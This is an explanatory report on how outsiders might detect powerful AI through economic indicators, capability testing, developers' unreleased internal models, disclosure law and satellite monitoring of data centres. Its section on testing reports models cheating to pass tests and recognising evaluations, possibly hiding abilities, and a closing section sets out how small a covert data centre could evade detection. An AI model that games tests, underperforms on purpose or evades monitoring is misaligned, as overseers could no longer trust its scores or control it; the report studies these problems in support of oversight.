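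A technology has to spread before it can change national totals. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist*, explains that economists would need to know how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how much it improves their output on particular tasks. It cites an estimate that the share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs rose from 31 to 41 per cent in the year to November 2025. If those workers used it for a tenth of their hours and produced 30 per cent more in that time, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.41 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 1.2 per cent. A gain of that size, spread over several years, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

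A new technology may even reduce output and productivity at first, while firms pay for new equipment and retrain staff. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett quoted a research survey by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who note that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation. Kokotajlo called Barnett's point excellent.

Price indices also hide some of the change. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical economy that makes 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, all priced at $1 each. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it. Output has tripled at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but has risen by only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. Statisticians who value past output at recent prices therefore give little weight to goods that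 have become cheap, and their growth figures mostly reflect the goods that technology has changed least.

The essay somewhat overstates the problem for the United States, where statisticians have since 1996 calculated growth from each year to the next using both years' prices. In the example, that method gives roughly twofold growth, the geometric mean of the two answers. But brass's share of spending has still fallen from half to a third, so the next large increase in brass production will add less to measured growth.

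The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks the difficulty goes deeper than measurement. Real consumption growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by their shares of spending:

growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is a good's share of spending and g is the growth in its quantity. In one of Trammell's examples, people at first consume only food, whose quantity grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose quantity also grows, but by only 1 per cent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent, even though they have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

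AI that invented many new goods could have the same effect, so GDP might grow at a moderate pace even while robots transformed daily life. Trammell still takes explosive growth very seriously. If machines could make everything, including more machines, he thinks a natural central case would be growth at a million to ten million times today's rate, partly because some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Yet he sees a 50% chance that growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate.

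Some AI work barely shows up in GDP. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short LessWrong post, considers whether regulation could keep strong AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, so that very capable tools exist but don't make everybody rich. Kokotajlo suggested that rival superpowers might keep most of their best AI research off the market. National accounts value most government services at what they cost to provide, so a defence ministry that builds a model able to disable a rival's power grid adds no more to GDP than one that spends the same amount on a model that fails.

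### The Stanford tracker

The most systematic attempt to find AI in economic data comes from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. It builds on a 2021 paper by William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, who asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which advances in computing would make growth rise ever faster. He concluded that it was not near. He proposed six tests:

- capital, such as machines and software, can readily replace labour
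- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the ratio of capital to output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating pace
- information technology's share of capital is rising
- more productivity growth is escaping the standard accounts

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. The researchers dropped the test of whether capital can replace labour because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and the test of missing productivity growth because nobody regularly publishes it. They left out the capital-to-output ratio because it could move either way: firms might pile up machines before output responds, but in a fully automated economy each machine might produce far more. They then added other series to make twelve indicators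 for the United States. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
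| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continues a long upward trend |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
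| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Continues a long upward trend |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slight uptick |

That makes two strong readings, four mild and six neutral. The June version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page had two strong, three mild and seven neutral. The difference is that interest rates moved from neutral to mild. The lab also renamed the page from Takeoff Tracker to Transformation Tracker. It found no decisive evidence in either version.

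To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for deviations that carry over from one period to the next. They then simulate many possible paths after 2019, all centred on the trend's level in 2010, and compare the latest one-year average with the simulations. An average between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong. An average at or below the 20th counts as contradictory, and anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

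The simulations are centred on 2010, so a series that was already rising before modern AI can score highly just by continuing to rise. Suppose a share stood at 40 per cent in 2010 and has risen by 0.2 points a year since, reaching 43.2 per cent in 2026. If 95 per cent of the simulated values fall below 43 per cent, the researchers grade this as strong evidence, even though the trend did not change when AI arrived. They chose this method because they regard a persistent trend as evidence in itself. The lab describes both series with strong readings as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither indicates a recent effect of AI.

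Chance accounts for some of the other readings. If all twelve series fluctuated around their 2010 levels, we would expect about two mild readings and perhaps one strong one. The count is higher than that, but several of the series measure related things and tend to move together.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Most of the twelve indicators describe changes that have already happened. Interest rates also reflect what investors expect, so in principle they could give earlier warning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real rates, which exclude inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will make people rich or kill them. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then have to offer savers more. A simplified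 version of the standard formula is:

r = ρ + θg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is expected consumption growth, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2 per cent with no risk of extinction, r is 3 per cent. It rises to 11 per cent if they expect growth of 10 per cent, or if they still expect 2 per cent but see an 8 per cent yearly chance of extinction. A monitor therefore can't tell from a high rate whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

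Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their original post. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The recent rise in ten-year rates doesn't show which is right, because government borrowing or heavy business investment can also raise rates.

The link between growth and saving is open to question too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that it depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, people have less reason to save for later. If it brings new things worth waiting for, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, a dollar may be worth more in the future than now, and people may save more. Interest rates also can't reflect a secret programme unless investors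 learn or guess that it exists.

### Young workers and the disagreement over jobs

Employment data come out monthly and cover particular occupations, so they might reveal AI's effects before GDP does. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses ADP payroll records to track 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It sorts more than 730 occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 3.8 per cent a year from November 2022 to April 2026, or about 12 per cent in total, while employment in the least exposed grew by 2.0 per cent a year. Across all ages the gap was modest, with employment growing by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed.

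A change like this could easily go unnoticed in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the sample, and the most exposed occupations employed 38 per cent of the sample. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed occupations made up under 3 per cent of employment, and the decline in their numbers removed only about one job in a thousand each year.

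Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior employment. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that it fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, which suggests AI contributed. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Tucker's adjusted figures suggest some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, while Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors.

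The Danish result seriously weakens the claim that AI is replacing junior staff, because if it were, a firm's own use of AI should affect how many junior staff it employs. However, the Stanford researchers find steeper declines where people hand whole tasks to AI than where they work alongside it. Even if we knew whether AI was replacing junior staff, we would learn little about how dangerous it is. Customer service is among the occupations where young workers' employment has fallen most, and a model can take over much of that work without being able to design a pathogen.

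### When the statistics move and the danger doesn't

An investment boom can also cause a false alarm. If companies spend heavily on data centres, then electricity generation, interest rates and spending on information-processing equipment may all rise, whatever the companies plan to run there. The equipment share was about as high in the early 2000s as it is now, after firms had bought huge numbers of computers for the internet boom, and there was no dangerous AI then.

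Productivity figures can mislead in the same way. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, the director of the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity had risen by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average annual rise over the past decade. He saw this as the start of a harvest phase, in which earlier investment in AI begins to pay off. His estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace.

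Another explanation, from *The Economist*, was that tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from relatively low-productivity industries such as farming and construction, and that temporary employment had dropped sharply. If 90 workers each produce $80 an hour and 10 each produce $30, average output is $75 an hour. If two of the lower-paid group leave, the average rises to about $75.92, a gain of 1.2 per cent, even though no worker has become more productive and total output has fallen. Brynjolfsson's own lab still graded labour productivity growth as neutral that July.

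### Dangers that would show up in the data

Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for dangers that need only a few copies of a capable system, and weaker for broad automation, which would change what millions of people do and who gets paid for it. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed economic models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that AI which replaces labour in production typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. Either change would eventually move several of the tracker's indicators, even if the price indices missed part of the growth.

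Large-scale military production would probably also show up in economic data. A state that wanted AI to build millions of drones would need factories, metals, electronics and power, and buying them would change trade and energy figures even if the state kept its military budget secret. If machines were doing most of the work, capital's share along the electronics supply chain should climb towards 100 per cent, which would mean no human labour at any stage. In July 2026 that share was flat or slightly falling in the United States, which is reasonable evidence that no such industry existed there.

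The tracker is designed to measure economic change, not danger. Its researchers deliberately chose direct measures of AI's economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators". They expect the effects to show up in these measures eventually, which may be too late for someone watching for danger. Connacher Murphy, one of the researchers, regards AI's economic and social impacts as strong proxies for its capabilities. That is plausible for abilities that firms sell widely, but a developer can use a model for months before selling it to anyone.

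## How much of what AI can do stays hidden inside its developer?

Testing an AI model shows what it can do more directly than counting its developer's chips or waiting for employment figures. Testers give the model tasks and record how often it succeeds. But they need access to the model, and the leading developers have stronger models that only their own staff can use. Even with access, testers can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

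### How capability tests work

Most tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some consist of exam questions, while others give the model control of a computer and ask it to fix a program or break into a practice network. One benchmark can be much harder than another, so a score of 70 per cent means little by itself. Researchers have therefore looked for common scales on which to compare results from different benchmarks.

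One such scale is human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and compared those times with the success rates of AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

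The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a different method. Epoch AI takes scores from 41 benchmarks and fits them to a single scale with item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In a simple form, the formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results, so analysts can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 73 per cent. A model 40 points above it should score 98 per cent, and a further 10 points would add only about 1 percentage point to its score. Easy benchmarks therefore stop distinguishing between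 strong models, and Epoch has to keep adding harder ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a calculation that doesn't use release dates or training compute. That makes the index a useful check on estimates based on compute, and the paper proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in progress. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave scores of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 159 for Claude Opus 5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and soon afterwards found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Fable 5.2 was released five months after Fable 5 and scored 13 points higher. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gain equals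 nearly a year of progress at the earlier rate.

An overall score can hide a jump in one dangerous ability, so someone worried about cyberattacks should look at cyber benchmarks separately. Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR gave this as one reason Anthropic's in-house version of the index might exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

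### Who gets to test which models

Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders can test one before release only if the developer gives them access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download.

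Invited testers work on the developer's terms. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In return, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a second version it called "railfree", which apparently lacked the usual safeguards.

Testers who use only the public product may not be measuring the model they think they are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 shares its base model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter trips, an older model answers instead, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis found happened on about 8 per cent of tasks. The public score is therefore least informative about abilities in those three fields, which are the ones that worry governments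 most.

### How testers can underestimate a model

Testers also have to draw out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They choose its instructions and tools, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. The Decoder describes a programming test in which Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7 per cent on its lowest effort setting and 89.8 per cent on "high". It scored slightly lower on the two highest settings because it tended to produce complicated solutions with more mistakes, so testers could find the best setting only by trying several.

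Trying several is expensive. One full run of Artificial Analysis's main index cost nearly $10,000 with Fable 5, twice as much as with its predecessor. Developers can spend far more than that on a problem they care about. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much compute to run their own models as the public does. So a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if an attacker or a state could pay for a much longer attempt.

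A model can also score too high by cheating, which means getting the mark without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in the test files. METR detected so much cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol that the model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on the scoring rule. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, and the lower one may be too low, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly.

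### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are taking a test, and may behave better or hide an ability as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the published account of that model's tests, that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of automated safety audits.

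Newer models say less often that they suspect they are being tested. The safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced this suspicion far less than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, questioned a similar decline in Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. Counting only stated suspicions can't show whether the models are worse at recognising tests or recognise them without saying so.

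Testers can reduce this uncertainty with deeper access. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system read the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Both checks depend on the developer to hand over the reasoning and answer truthfully.

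### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a gap between internal and public models. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but judged it too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to find and repair flaws in their own software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first to get access. The public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June.

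Anthropic's own staff had access earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The general public therefore waited about four months for access, and the selected partners waited about two.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI published a review of all the public evidence it could find. It found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The British government's AI Security Institute had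 access to the model and tested it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports gains, with continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on its in-house index, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later and went on general sale, was within a point of that trend. Anyone who tracked only Anthropic's public models that spring would have missed the jump, and outsiders learned of it because Anthropic chose to announce it.

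Restricted releases seem to be getting more common. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Anthropic is also delaying the general release of some newer models until it has better filters against misuse. Restricting access may protect the public, but it also means outsiders must wait longer to test the strongest systems.

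### How long developers keep models to themselves

A gap of several months between training a model and releasing it is not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. No law requires developers to publish when their staff start using a model, so most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from voluntary disclosures.

The fullest of these is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate is based partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third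 in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published on 5 November, at least three months after the first was finished. METR also mentions a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

An Anthropic system card had estimated the acceleration at 1.7-fold, and the estimate rose to 1.9-fold when METR included these models. thezvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could still have believed that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

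The same delay also hides more when progress is faster. Suppose a company keeps each model for four months before release. At 14 index points a year, the public's best model would be nearly 5 points behind the company's. At 1.9 times that rate, it would be about 9 points behind.

### Using AI to do AI research

Internal use matters most when developers use a model to build its successors, because any gain carries over into later models. Outsiders can also see less of this use than of any other. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so an analyst counting the company's chips would have had no reason to suspect the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

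Even the developer has trouble measuring how much AI speeds up its own work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Counts of output are not much better as evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

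Anthropic's published assessments have not been a reliable substitute for outside access. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the evidence, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support the conclusion. METR later compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

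METR's own report is also hard to check. METR had access to compute figures, scores for unreleased models, records of spending on AI agents and about 15 staff interviews, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public version, and it cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. That is still much better than trusting the company alone, because METR could say which findings depended on the removed evidence, and it takes no payment for this work.

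### Could anyone check Amodei's delay?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei argues that the delay is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

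Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. The usual indicators wouldn't help, because Anthropic has other work for its chips whether or not a big pretraining run is under way. The next model's release date wouldn't show when the run started either, because a mid-2027 launch could follow a run that began in either month.

The best evidence for the delay is another of Anthropic's own documents. In its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches, which is scathing about the announcement, believes there was some delay. The prospectus doesn't show exactly how long the delay was, or whether the run would otherwise have started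 in November.

To check that, an evaluator would need a plan written before the announcement, logs showing which jobs ran on which chips, and a complete list of the data centres the company owns or rents, in case the run had started elsewhere. The 14-day rule would be harder to check because it exempts safety research, so the evaluator would have to look at what staff did with the model and decide which experiments were really about safety. Amodei's essay calls for evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", and they could make both checks. Until such evaluators are in place and free to publish, outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic kept either promise.

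### What the law requires

Current law mostly requires disclosure when a developer releases a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Developers make these assessments themselves, and the public has no right to see the summaries. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

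The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's development. They must send the Commission's AI Office a full report on the model by the time they put it on the European market, so they may never have to submit one for a model they keep in-house.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but by then the developer could have been using it internally for months. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do more about this hidden period by putting government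 evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would require a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder, evaluators would also be rated and assigned, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. Six months is a long interval for a company that finished training three models between July and October.

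### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Details of a model's hacking skills could help criminals, and details of how a company stores its models could help thieves. A rival who learns which research methods work can also copy them without repeating the failed experiments. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, used this argument to defend the cuts to METR's report in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster and so increase the danger.

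Outside evaluators can also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Secrecy makes evaluators' work worse as well as harder to check. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes how METR prepared a report on risks at four AI companies. METR had to justify every question in advance, so it could ask about dangers it had already thought of but couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss them, and when more experts finally saw the material, they raised considerations that the small group had missed.

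The blog's author would prefer companies to share nearly all their research with one another and the public, but concedes that this would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. McCandlish's argument is strong against publication on that scale, but much weaker against showing the evidence in confidence to officials with the power to act on it. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report.

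## How large an AI data centre could a state hide?

Testers can't examine a model they don't know exists, so monitors would have to find a covert project by looking for its chips. Using public sources, they can usually find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner hasn't tried to hide it. If a state does try to hide one, researchers can't rule out a secret site with up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the state could also spread its chips over many smaller sites. Even 10,000 H100-equivalents could train a model that some proposed treaties would forbid.

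### How analysts find data centres

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI sites. Its *Methodology* says researchers start with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, then look for official documents. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because of their diesel backup generators. The application often gives the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. Owners often install enough backup power to cover a site's peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites.

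If the documents give only a rough location, the researchers search satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also found an Amazon data centre and a Microsoft one by accident while looking for a Meta data centre in a business park.

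A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but analysts can usually identify it by the combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They sometimes also use thermal images from drones to help determine whether a site is running.

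Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. The figure was about 15 per cent in November 2025 and 44 per cent, across 86 sites, in September 2026. The latest estimate has a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent because total world capacity is uncertain. Most of the remainder is probably not secret, since Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and omits many sites below 100 megawatts (MW). *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that other public lists vary in completeness and accuracy, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

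Permits have exposed plans in China too. In 2025, Bloomberg used them to identify 39 planned data centres, mostly in the western region of Xinjiang, whose operators intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States did not allow China to buy. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the operators had told the authorities which chips they planned to use. Bloomberg also spoke to more than a dozen people who knew about American investigations into chip smuggling. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that none had known about the construction in Xinjiang.

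The permits showed what the operators wanted, not whether they obtained the chips. The operators were also commercial firms following ordinary planning rules, and a government could exempt a secret site from those rules. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China may both pool chips in clusters of 100,000 or more and keep outsiders uncertain about its strengths and weaknesses. Pooling chips makes it harder to maintain that uncertainty, because big clusters are the easiest to see.

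### Estimating a site's size from its cooling

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's computing power from the equipment that removes the heat. Epoch AI uses this formula:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers use. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed almost exactly the same figure. To estimate the number of chips, they divide the power by the amount that each chip and its supporting equipment need. They often guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

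Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. A site that seems to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents might therefore hold as few as 50,000 or as many as 200,000. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures it could compare them with, although it had used some of the same data to adjust the model.

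Analysts can make bigger mistakes if they misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres are also difficult because they have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Amazon wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so a state that was trying could presumably hide a data centre at least as well. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

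Analysts may know where a data centre is and how much power it uses without knowing who is using its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. A state could therefore hide a covert project inside a publicly known commercial data centre.

### Sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site could be before each detection method stopped working. They assumed that an H100-equivalent and the equipment around it together need about a kilowatt.

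| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Hard to pick out | Harder still |
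| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive to find | Nothing distinctive to find |

A data centre becomes much easier to hide as it shrinks from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves a much larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW, so its designers would choose air-cooled chillers, which are also common on supermarkets and offices. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

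The main evidence for placing the limit near 10,000 is a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to detect data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the test sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single study. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods they don't publish.

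The sample contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. The test also can't show how well the program would find a site whose owner had buried the cooling equipment or disguised the building as a factory. A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million would give analysts a thousand false leads.

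Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Data centres use a lot of power steadily, day and night, whereas demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, and American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low but still few enough to investigate. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

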